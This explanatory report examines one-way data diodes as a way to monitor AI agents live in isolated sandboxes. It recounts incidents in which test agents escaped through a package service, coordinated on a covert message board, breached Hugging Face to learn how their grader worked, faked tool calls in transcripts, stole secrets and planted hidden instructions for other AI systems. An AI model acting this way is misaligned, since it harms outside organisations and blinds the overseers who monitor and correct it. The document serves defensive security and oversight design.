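# One-way data paths for monitoring AI agents in isolated sandboxes

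## Isolated agent evaluations and what "outbound" means

A one-way data path is a connection between two computer networks that carries data in only one direction. Military and intelligence agencies use such connections around classified networks, and nuclear power plants use them to protect safety-critical systems. A newer use may be to watch an AI agent live while keeping it isolated. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a shell or a browser, to act over many steps. Developers and independent evaluators test capable agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that execute the agent's actions, because the tests often check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network. Researchers elsewhere want to follow these tests live, but an agent might misuse any connection that lets them do so. The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's evaluation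 sandbox showed that isolation can fail.

Three established tools are relevant to this problem. A one-way link, or data diode, is a connection whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a working transmitter at just one end. Story and den Besten (2026) point out in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* that an attacker who hacks a firewall can rewrite its rules, whereas a diode's limit is physical. A guard inspects data passing between two networks and blocks whatever its rules do not allow. Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them, so that an intruder in one zone does not automatically reach the rest.

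### The parts of an agent evaluation

An agent evaluation has four parts: the model, a program that relays the model's tool calls, the sandbox, and a grader. In a task that asks an agent to find a password hidden on a simulated server, for example, the relaying program starts by sending the model the task and a list of available tools. The model can only produce text, so to look inside a directory it writes a request for the shell tool that includes the command to run. The program runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. The grader then compares the answer, or the final state of the sandbox, with what the task required.

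The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published its version of this arrangement, which uses its open-source framework, Inspect. In an August 2025 post, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, AISI explains that Inspect sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. AISI considers this a security feature because Inspect starts everything that happens inside. The post describes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can call and whether it can run code, host isolation keeps it from escaping into the host machine, and network isolation controls which outside systems it can reach. Evaluators choose the level of isolation to match the risk, from ordinary containers (lightweight compartments that share the host's operating system) to full virtual machines.

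According to *Sandboxing*, AISI's current documentation for Inspect, a tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work it hands over through a particular interface runs in the sandbox container. The configuration that Inspect generates for Docker, a common container system, turns off the container's network. That setting does not restrict the evaluation process or the model provider, and a web search tool still works. If an evaluator supplies a custom configuration without the setting, the container gets Docker's default, a network with outbound internet access.

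Even with the network off, information leaves the sandbox at every step, because the results of each command have to be returned to the model. By default, Inspect accepts up to 10 MB of output from a command and reads files of up to 100 MB. Whatever the agent's code prints therefore reaches a program outside the sandbox, and AISI names injection attacks on Inspect's Python code as a possible future risk. AISI also warns that a capable model may get root (full administrative control) inside its container. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their containers.

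### What observers want to see

A score alone gives an observer little information, since a zero on a hacking task could mean that the model tried and failed, that it declined to try, or that a tool broke. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals, tool faults and distinctive ways that models fail, all of which can be found only by reading the record of a run. During a run, observers receive that record live as a monitoring stream of the agent's reasoning text, tool calls, outputs and system logs.

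AISI's *Control Channel* documents Inspect's tools for watching a live run. For each attempt at a task, a table shows the time since the last activity, the operation in progress and the amount of text processed, so a watcher can distinguish a model still writing a long answer from a hung shell command. Other commands fetch the latest events or the conversation so far. An operator can also pause the run, cancel an attempt, or cancel one stuck tool call and let the attempt continue.

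All of this goes through a local connection that other machines, and even other users of the same machine, cannot reach. A one-way outbound link could let a remote observer watch the evaluation but not pause or cancel it, since those commands need an inbound path. Inspect's read commands wouldn't work over such a link either, because they are requests that wait for a reply. The evaluation side would have to send everything an observer might need without being asked.

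AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise of 122 runs across seven models, deliberately conducted with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity began on 25 July 2026. On 28 July, general security monitoring alerted AISI's security team to data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and the institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had built nothing to monitor the evaluation as it ran. It concedes that such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now adding it. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent had broken out of its sandbox.

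### Four meanings of "outbound"

An agent with "outbound capability" may be able to hold a two-way session with an outside system, send information out, harm the software that receives its data, or influence the people or models that read what it writes. AISI's incident involved all four in some form, and they need different defences. An outward one-way link prevents only the two-way session, so the other three need other controls.

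In a two-way session, the agent acts, sees the response and adapts. The most serious episode in AISI's incident depended on such feedback. An agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It could not have known about the objection without replies from GitHub. A link that can physically carry data only out of the sandbox brings no replies, provided there is no separate return path (a route by which an answer can reach the sender).

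A program can send information out without receiving a reply. Lampson (1973) described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asking how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. The program might write the data to a file that the owner reads later, which Lampson called a storage channel. It might encode the data in the bill for its services, a legitimate channel, since the owner has to see the bill. Or it might vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program can read a message in the system's changing speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one not intended to carry information. Such a channel may be very slow, but with a suitable code it can carry the message reliably however small the effect on the machine, as long as the effect is not zero.

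A monitoring stream is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, like the bill, but it can carry far more data. Lampson's remedies fit it badly. Total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program, would leave observers with nothing to watch. Lampson also thought it impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. Another remedy, masking, has the customer determine everything that goes into a channel. That can work for a bill, which the customer can compute from the vendor's published specifications, but nobody can determine in advance what an agent will write, since the purpose of the test is to find that out. The remaining option is to limit how much leaks. Lampson noted that restricting the form of a bill can cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that a customer who can accept some leakage through covert channels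 may limit their capacity instead of closing them.

Data can also harm the system that opens it. For example, according to AISI's *Log Files*, a user can resume an interrupted Inspect evaluation from its log, and the retry runs code named in the log, including the task file and the scorers. AISI therefore tells users to retry only logs they trust. A tampered log could cross a one-way link without transmission errors and still cause a researcher's machine to run an attacker's code. Logs can reach several gigabytes, so checking them by eye is impractical.

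The agent can still target the people and models that read its output. In AISI's incident, an agent invented identities to pressure a project maintainer and planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might pick them up. This technique, prompt injection, works on a model that monitors an evaluation as well as on a coding assistant. For this reason, AISI treats all free text from the agent under test as untrusted. Inspect's commands for reading individual attempts return only metadata, such as timings and tool names, unless the user explicitly asks for content. A monitoring model that never sees the agent's text by any route cannot be manipulated by an injection in it, but it also cannot read the agent's reasoning, which is much of what observers want. AISI advises assuming that a monitor that does read the text is exposed, and limiting what it can do. The same caution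 seems sensible for human readers, because the agent could persuade a person to act for it outside the sandbox, which would restore some of the interaction that the one-way link removed.

### Two rules for the direction of flow

One-way links rest on two rules from the 1970s, one about secrecy and the other about integrity, meaning protection against corruption by less trusted sources. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the work on secrecy with a mathematical model of a computer system that gave precise meanings to "security" and "compromise". The model came to assign a security level to every subject (a user or running program) and every object (such as a file). A subject may read an object only if its own level is at least as high. That alone would not stop a program with high clearance from copying a secret into a public file, so the model adds a restriction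 on writing. In the 1976 version, if a subject can read object *a* and alter object *b* at the same time, then

level(*a*) ≤ level(*b*).

Information can therefore stay at its level or move up, but never down. It follows by induction that a system that starts secure remains secure if every step obeys the rules.

Biba's report for the US Air Force, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), reverses the scheme. Its best-known policy gives each subject and object an integrity level, which represents how trustworthy it is. A program may not read data less trusted than itself or alter data more trusted than itself, so information moves between levels only from more trusted to less trusted.

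Story and den Besten connect both models to hardware. If information cannot physically leave a system, its secrets stay secret even after an attacker takes it over. If a system cannot physically receive anything from less trusted systems, they cannot compromise it. Classified networks mostly use one-way links for secrecy, and the link points inward, from a less classified network to a more classified one. Malicious software might come in with the data, but it cannot send anything back over the link. Nuclear plants and similar sites use them for integrity. They need to protect the control network, which runs the physical equipment, so the link usually points outward. Engineers in an office can read the plant's measurements but cannot send it commands over that link.

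An agent sandbox raises concerns about both secrecy and integrity. Ray (2018), in course slides from Colorado State University, observes that using a single label for both prevents any information from moving between levels, because the secrecy model allows only upward flow and the integrity model allows only downward flow. Separate labels avoid this deadlock. Suppose the isolated side holds a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and an agent that nobody yet trusts. That side is then higher in secrecy and lower in integrity than the researchers' network outside. The secrecy rule allows information to flow only inward. The integrity rule does too, because the outside network must not take in data from the less trusted agent. A monitoring stream flows outward, so it breaks both rules.

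Neither precedent therefore fully fits the sandbox. An inward-only link, as used in classified systems, would keep the weights in and protect the outside world, but observers would see nothing. An outward-only link, as used in industrial plants, lets observers receive the monitoring stream and blocks attackers from entering through it. But plant operators trust the equipment that sends the measurements, while evaluators testing an agent can't assume the sender is trustworthy.

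How much secrecy matters depends partly on where the model is hosted, since a sandbox that only executes commands for a model running elsewhere need not contain any weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft aimed at protecting AI developers from the most capable state attackers. It places the weights in enclaves inside an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks, and places AI models' research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. A physical limit on the bandwidth leaving each enclave is meant to stop the weights from getting out even if other defences fail. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of that threat, and include no measures specific to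 it in this version.

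## The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's evaluation sandbox

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

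The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In each task, the agent must attack a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the misuse filters it applies to its public models, to measure the agents' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. Persistence mattered because some tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

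### The package service

The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents often need to install software. OpenAI therefore gave them access to Artifactory, a package manager made by JFrog, which OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory could download packages from the internet for agents. Each sandbox thus had a two-way connection to a service with internet access, and OpenAI relied on that service's software to limit what agents could do with it. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the software and used them to make it send requests they chose and return the replies.

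On 9 July, one agent gained root on the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through Artifactory, using the exception for packages in the general ban on outbound traffic.

The agents also used Artifactory to communicate with one another. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they shared the service and, at first, the same credentials. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into an improvised message board. OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt Artifactory in early July. Within three days, agents had made a new one using directory names.

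Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the new board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They thought this would not be enough, because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect a grader that would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the flags alone would have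 earned full marks.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. The first confirmed command on a Hugging Face worker ran at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. According to OpenAI, agents went from controlling a single worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They controlled the machines without a direct connection by leaving commands in a public Hugging Face dataset. A program on the compromised workers collected the commands and put the results in the same dataset. Any store that both sides can read and write can serve as a return path.

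### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI does not say why. The alert may have looked less serious than it was because agents in a hacking test routinely scan networks. Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory on the evening of 26 June, but responders did not discover this until 5 July.

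The alert of 5 July came after heavy traffic from the agents had knocked Artifactory offline. This time responders discovered the agents' administrator access, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. They then blocked the flaw behind that access and started a rebuilt service. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, with Artifactory still able to fetch from the internet for agents. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

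OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of agents communicating with each other. But the responders of 27 June had identified the board, and another team had seen such activity a month earlier.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses language models to separate real security signals from noise. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them. The attackers had spread through its servers over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

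OpenAI received its own alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory. This was almost eight days after the first command on a Hugging Face worker. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents gained root on a host machine and read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the agents had collected. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

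### What reasoning monitors could have caught

Before the incident, OpenAI used monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces as it works. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

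OpenAI's estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One described the use of a leaked token against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But OpenAI made the estimate in retrospect, after using its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. Monitors could not be tuned this way for a new kind of incident. "More than a day" before 11 July could also mean 9 or 10 July, when agents were already on the internet. And paging someone would have achieved little if they had decided, like the staff on 27 June, to let the run continue.

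Monitoring also depends on an accurate record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts they examined, at least 96, contained faked tool calls. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes they found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, not people. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler fakes. OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors receive a different record from the one it gave the investigators.

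For remote observers, it therefore matters where the evaluation side records its logs and whether agents can reach that point. In this incident, the reasoning text was probably the more reliable part of the record, because agents showed little interest in altering it and setting up a fake took steps visible in the transcript.

The agents also produced far more text than people could read. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in API credits over six days and delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that took them some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Researchers watching live would have less time and would have to rely at least as heavily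 on AI to read the transcripts.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI took its first measures on 20 July. It blocked ExploitGym from running, initially denied all outbound network access from its research sandboxes, and required the sandboxes to use small virtual machines. It later removed Artifactory from that environment.

The longer-term plan in OpenAI's technical report assumes that an agent may take over any single machine or service. High-risk sandboxes are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached internet-access service that some work requires. Two independent sets of network limits enforce this, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, and further controls aim to stop a compromised machine from changing its own limits. Untrusted code from models must run in virtual machines that restrict access to the host. These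 layers make another escape less likely because an agent would have to defeat more than one. The plan does not include a physically one-way connection.

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds.

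The new pausing rule could have made a difference on 19 July. That day's alert came from a security tool, not a reasoning monitor, but if the rule had covered it, the run would have been paused by about 13:03, even if notification and assessment had taken 30 minutes each. The agents didn't read the cloud secrets until 14:43. It is less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June, when the responders confirmed the activity and judged that the run could continue. The rule would allow the same decision if staff can treat real activity as a false positive because it is part of a hacking test.

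Outsiders have done little to check these remedies. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave safeguards and planned fixes out of their investigation. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

### Would one-way links have stopped it?

OPSWAT sells one-way links. Dutta, a marketing manager there, says in *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout* that a design based on these links would have blocked the attack "at every stage". The post lists three stages: the escape, access to the test solutions, and the theft of data. In the proposed design, the agents work in an environment with no physical path out, and a package service inside it receives approved software over an inward one-way link.

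The argument is sound for this escape. Agents got out because Artifactory would fetch things from the internet at their request and return them. If its only link to the outside had carried data inward and not outward, no request could have left, however many software flaws the agents found. Agents found another flaw less than two days after OpenAI repaired Artifactory, and a physical limit would not have depended on that repair. The drawback is that agents would lose live fetching and could install only what someone had already sent in.

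A one-way link protects an environment only if the operator has removed every other connection, including any two-way connection to a model running elsewhere. OpenAI's environment had several other ways out. On 26 May, agents used a separate web cache, which OpenAI provided for tasks that needed online material, to write to Hugging Face and set up a relay there. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials created new public entry points to OpenAI's cloud network. Cloud customers configure their networks largely through software, so an attacker with enough access can reconfigure them.

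Dutta's other two stages add little to the post's argument. The post treats the test solutions as within reach of the agents' working environment, but the agents looked for them on another company's servers, which they could reach only because they had already escaped. The theft of Hugging Face's data depended on the same escape. A single barrier around the sandbox would have prevented all of this, which is a good reason to want one, but the post in effect counts that reason three times. Hugging Face could hardly have put its public service behind a one-way link, since the service has to accept uploads and answer requests.

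The post also leaves out much of what went wrong inside OpenAI. The message board ran on a service within the research network, so agents could have kept writing to each other there without internet access. Preventing that requires segmentation to separate the agents from one another.

A one-way boundary would not have kept the agents from taking over machines on their own side of it. They gained administrator access to Artifactory, root access on the virtual machine containing a sandbox, and eventually control of a research cluster. Cutting off the internet might have slowed them, because on 19 July they adapted a publicly available attack they had retrieved, but they had also found new flaws in Artifactory themselves. An agent confined behind the boundary could still damage the evaluation. With credentials like those for OpenAI's security sensors, it could perhaps also interfere with what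 observers see.

People decided to let the run continue on 27 June, and better hardware would not have changed that decision. Better hardware might even have made it easier to defend, since staff who believe agents cannot get out have less reason to stop a test.

Live observation also complicates the proposed design. A site that takes packages in and sends a monitoring stream out has a link in each direction. The two links can form a return path if something outside reads the stream and that affects what goes in.

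### Comparable incidents elsewhere

Other developers' disclosures that summer mostly involved a simpler failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic found them in a review of 141,006 test runs, which it began after OpenAI's disclosure. The models did not have to break out, because the test environment, run by the testing firm Irregular, had open internet access. This resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies, and according to the prompt the environment had no internet access. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

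The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic identified them only in late July. It says checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had a similar incident, again after Irregular inadvertently left internet access open. According to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, Irregular called it the same environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed and said it involved no sandbox escape. Google confirmed three intrusions during tests that Irregular ran in May. In each, the model stopped after determining that it had accessed a real company's systems. Willison points out that Google knew about the intrusions in July but disclosed them only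 when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

These cases are arguably stronger evidence for one-way hardware than OpenAI's case. An inward-only fibre cannot carry a request out however it is configured, whereas a wrong setting can open a network that everyone believes is closed. Someone would still have to install the hardware and check for other connections, and in these tests nobody had made sure that the environment was closed. One-way hardware would not have suited AISI's test that July because the agents used the internet to download tools.

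It is hard to tell how often isolation fails. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That total combines different kinds of failure and, as Google's delay suggests, can include only incidents that companies disclose or others discover.

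## How a one-way link carries a live stream

The hardware of a one-way link is simple because it is half of an ordinary optical connection. The software is harder because most network programs also rely on the return path. A monitoring stream has to cross the link without any confirmation to the sender that data arrived.

### The hardware

Ordinary fibre equipment often uses two fibres, one for each direction. Each end has a light source for transmitting and an optical sensor for receiving. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), a report for Australia's defence research organisation, describes the essential feature of a diode as the absence of the cable that would carry light back from the receiving network. Anyone can confirm the direction by looking at the wiring. Fibre devices that send and receive through a single fibre are unsuitable.

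Leaving out the return fibre can stop the sender from working, because many transceivers need to detect an incoming signal. Stevens added a third transceiver only to shine a steady signal at the sender. Story and den Besten instead used a splitter, which sends part of the sender's light to the receiving machine and loops the rest back into the sender's own sensor. Without the loop, the automatic negotiation at the start of an Ethernet connection fails and no data moves. They covered the receiver's unused transmitter with electrical tape. The parts cost about $70.

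Commercial products use purpose-built components. The design that ST Engineering (2022) submitted for security certification has two motherboards with separate power supplies, joined only by a pair of optical modules. Both boards run Linux, but an attacker who took over either one still could not send light backwards, because the sending module has no sensor and the receiving module has no transmitter. The company assumes that the two networks have no other connection, that nobody can tamper with the device, and that its users are trustworthy and well trained.

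Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes one such link. An engineer there wanted to give remote users unclassified information from arms-control monitoring, whether they worked on classified or unclassified computers. The solution was a light-emitting diode facing a photodetector.

### Connections that expect replies

Most internet programs communicate through TCP, a protocol that uses replies to make delivery reliable. Before any data moves, one machine requests a connection, the other accepts, and the first confirms. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender retransmits anything unacknowledged. On a one-way link, the opening request gets no answer, so the connection never opens. The sender can also fail to find the receiver, because a computer on an Ethernet network normally broadcasts a request for another machine's hardware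 address and waits for the reply. Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand for some programs.

Software for one-way links therefore uses UDP, a simpler protocol that sends each packet without a handshake or acknowledgement. A unidirectional gateway combines the link with programs that hide this change from the systems on either side. Chan and Zhou (2022), in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, describe how this works for the equipment that monitors and controls power grids:

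1. A proxy on the sending side imitates the distant server. It completes the TCP handshake and acknowledges the data.
2. A second component, the protocol breaker, repackages the data for the one-way link. It may also encrypt the data and add error correction.
3. A proxy on the receiving side opens a new TCP connection to the real destination and delivers the data. Any replies from the destination stop there.

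ST Engineering's product converts data in a similar way for syslog (a common format for system logs), Kafka (a system for streaming records between programs), video and several other protocols. An evaluation that already exports its logs in one of these forms could probably use this kind of gateway with few changes.

The sending proxy's acknowledgement means only that the proxy has the data. If the receiving machine loses power, the program producing the log still gets an acknowledgement for every record. The run would continue normally while the observers saw nothing, and nobody on the sending side would know unless someone told them by another route.

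### The size of the stream

The text that agents produce takes up little of a modern link. Assume that 1,000 agents each produce 100 tokens a second, at 4 bytes a token:

1,000 × 100 × 4 = 400,000 bytes a second = 3.2 megabits a second.

The text would take up about 0.3% of a gigabit link. BAE Systems lists its diode at 100 megabits, 1 gigabit and 10 gigabits a second, so the text would fit easily even on the slowest version. A day of text would come to about 35 gigabytes.

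Other kinds of data are much larger. The assumptions in this table are also illustrative, and the values for real agents could be several times higher or lower.

| Data from 1,000 agents | Assumption for each agent | Megabits a second | Share of a gigabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 100 tokens a second | 3.2 | 0.3% |
| Whole conversation at every step | 100,000 tokens every 10 seconds | 320 | 32% |
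| Screenshots | One 500-kilobyte image every 5 seconds | 800 | 80% |
| Packet captures | 1 megabit a second of network traffic | 1,000 | 100% |

The second row matters because the program that relays tool calls usually sends the model the whole conversation at each step, so a stream that copied every request in full would repeat the same text many times. Sending only the new text avoids this, but if any of that text is lost, nothing later in the stream replaces it.

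Packet captures, which record all the traffic on a network, are hard to plan for because their size depends largely on what the agents do. A capture grows when an agent downloads a large file or scans a network. To send screenshots and captures on this scale, an operator would need a faster link or would have to be selective. For example, the operator could send images less often and keep full captures inside for later study.

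### Where data gets lost

Story and den Besten tested their home-made link between two small Linux computers and then between two Mac minis. Each trial sent one gigabit of random data and compared checksums, which are short fingerprints of a file, to see whether the data had arrived intact. They ran 10,000 trials for each combination of settings. They also wrote a bare-bones transfer program called minimal, which could log a fingerprint of every packet at both ends to identify which packets were missing.

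In the Linux tests of minimal, 99.99% of the lost packets had crossed the fibre and reached the receiving computer. They were lost there because the receiving program collected them too slowly and its buffer overflowed. Of 400,000 trials, 18,484 failed, and all but eight of the failures involved an overflow. By default, Linux limits the buffer to 213 kilobytes, which a gigabit link can fill in less than two milliseconds. A program that stops for longer than that to write out what it has received may lose packets that arrive in the meantime.

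The most effective change was to let one thread of the program read from the network while another wrote the data out. Larger packets also helped on Linux because the program had fewer of them to handle. With no speed limit, 9.85% of transfers succeeded when packets carried 1,472 bytes, and 99.95% when they carried 65,507 bytes. Enlarging the buffer to 8.4 megabytes raised the success rate for the smaller packets to 99.99%.

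Linux requires administrator rights for a buffer that large. Story and den Besten mostly avoided settings that need them, partly so that their findings would apply to phones. An organisation watching an evaluation controls its own receiving machine, so it could enlarge the buffer and should be able to get better results than many of theirs.

Slowing the sender is the traditional remedy, and Stevens built adjustable delays between packets into his software to do this. Slower sending usually helped in the new tests, but when the program minimal read and wrote in a single thread, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed and only 32.62% at 500 megabits a second. An operator can't assume a slow stream is safe without testing the receiving program at that speed.

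Still, a receiver should have plenty of time to read text from 1,000 agents. At 400,000 bytes a second, the text would fill the default buffer in about half a second and the larger one in 21 seconds. The danger comes from bursts. AISI's Inspect accepts up to 10 megabytes of output from one command, which would cross a gigabit link at full speed in 80 milliseconds and could overflow either buffer if the receiving program stalled.

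### Repairing a stream without replies

Since the receiver cannot request a missing packet, the sender has to prevent losses or send enough extra data to repair them. Rate control prevents losses by holding a burst in a queue on the sending side and releasing it at a pace the receiver can sustain, which adds delay.

The simplest way to repair losses is to send the data more than once. Pydiode, a fuller program that Story and den Besten wrote after studying the losses, groups packets into blocks of 100 and by default sends each block twice. The two copies of a packet are 100 places apart, so a run of up to 100 consecutive losses cannot remove both. Because losses came in clusters, sending each packet twice in a row would protect much less. Most clusters were well under 100 packets, although one Linux trial of minimal lost 109 packets close together.

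Forward error correction uses the extra capacity more efficiently. The sender computes repair packets from a group of data packets, and the receiver can use them to reconstruct missing data packets, up to a limit. UDPcast, an open-source program, can add 32 repair packets to every 128 data packets, and any 128 of those 160 packets are enough to recover the data.

A long burst can exceed that limit. *Lidi*, a program from France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, copies data streams over one-way links and adds 2% repair data by default. Its blocks hold about 735 kilobytes, or roughly 500 packets, so each block gets about ten repair packets. At this setting, the transfers that failed after an overflow lost a median of 57 packets. If most of those came from one block, ten repair packets could not replace them. With 50% repair data, or about 250 packets a block, every transfer succeeded.

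Sequence numbers let the receiver put packets in order and detect which are missing, but they don't recover the missing ones. Stevens's prototype gave every file and email a serial number. A program on the receiving side listed the missing numbers, and a person could pass the list to the sending side, which kept copies and could resend the missing items. The receiver can detect a gap only when a later item arrives, so Stevens also suggested that the sender regularly transmit a list of everything it had sent. If a list didn't arrive on time, that would also indicate a problem.

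Story and den Besten's Linux results show how much the settings matter:

| Program | Settings | Successful transfers | Average time for one gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | No repair options | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | No error correction, no speed limit | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets per 128, 750 Mbit/s limit | 100% | 3.98 s |
| Lidi | 2% repair data (default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
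| Lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | Each block sent once, no speed limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode | Each block sent twice, no speed limit | 100% | 2.35 s |

Netcat, a general-purpose tool for sending data over a network, reads and writes in one thread and cannot recover lost packets. The fastest reliable setting of Lidi carried about 620 megabits a second, compared with about 425 for pydiode and 250 for UDPcast. All three could carry the text of 1,000 agents many times over, but on this gigabit hardware none could carry the earlier example's 800 megabits a second of screenshots without losing data or falling behind.

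A perfect score in 10,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. The text stream takes just over five minutes to carry a gigabit, so at that failure rate a gigabit would be damaged about every 12 days. At netcat's failure rate, it would happen about every 85 minutes. Both figures are probably too pessimistic for a stream that runs much more slowly than the tests did. But short transfers are weak evidence of how equipment behaves over days. When Story and den Besten sent much longer streams between the Mac minis, the machines crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours.

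The test computers also had ordinary two-way connections to one another, which the experimenters used to control the transfers. A real installation can't have those, so its operators would find it harder to detect data loss on the link. Story and den Besten note that vendors of commercial products don't publish a comparable failure rate.

The choice of program also affects security, since the receiving software handles data from a machine that an agent might control. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of code and needs only Python's standard library. UDPcast has 7,709 lines. Lidi has 3,592 lines but depends on packages with about 887,000 more, and ideally someone would check all of that code for flaws.

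### What an observer sees when data is missing

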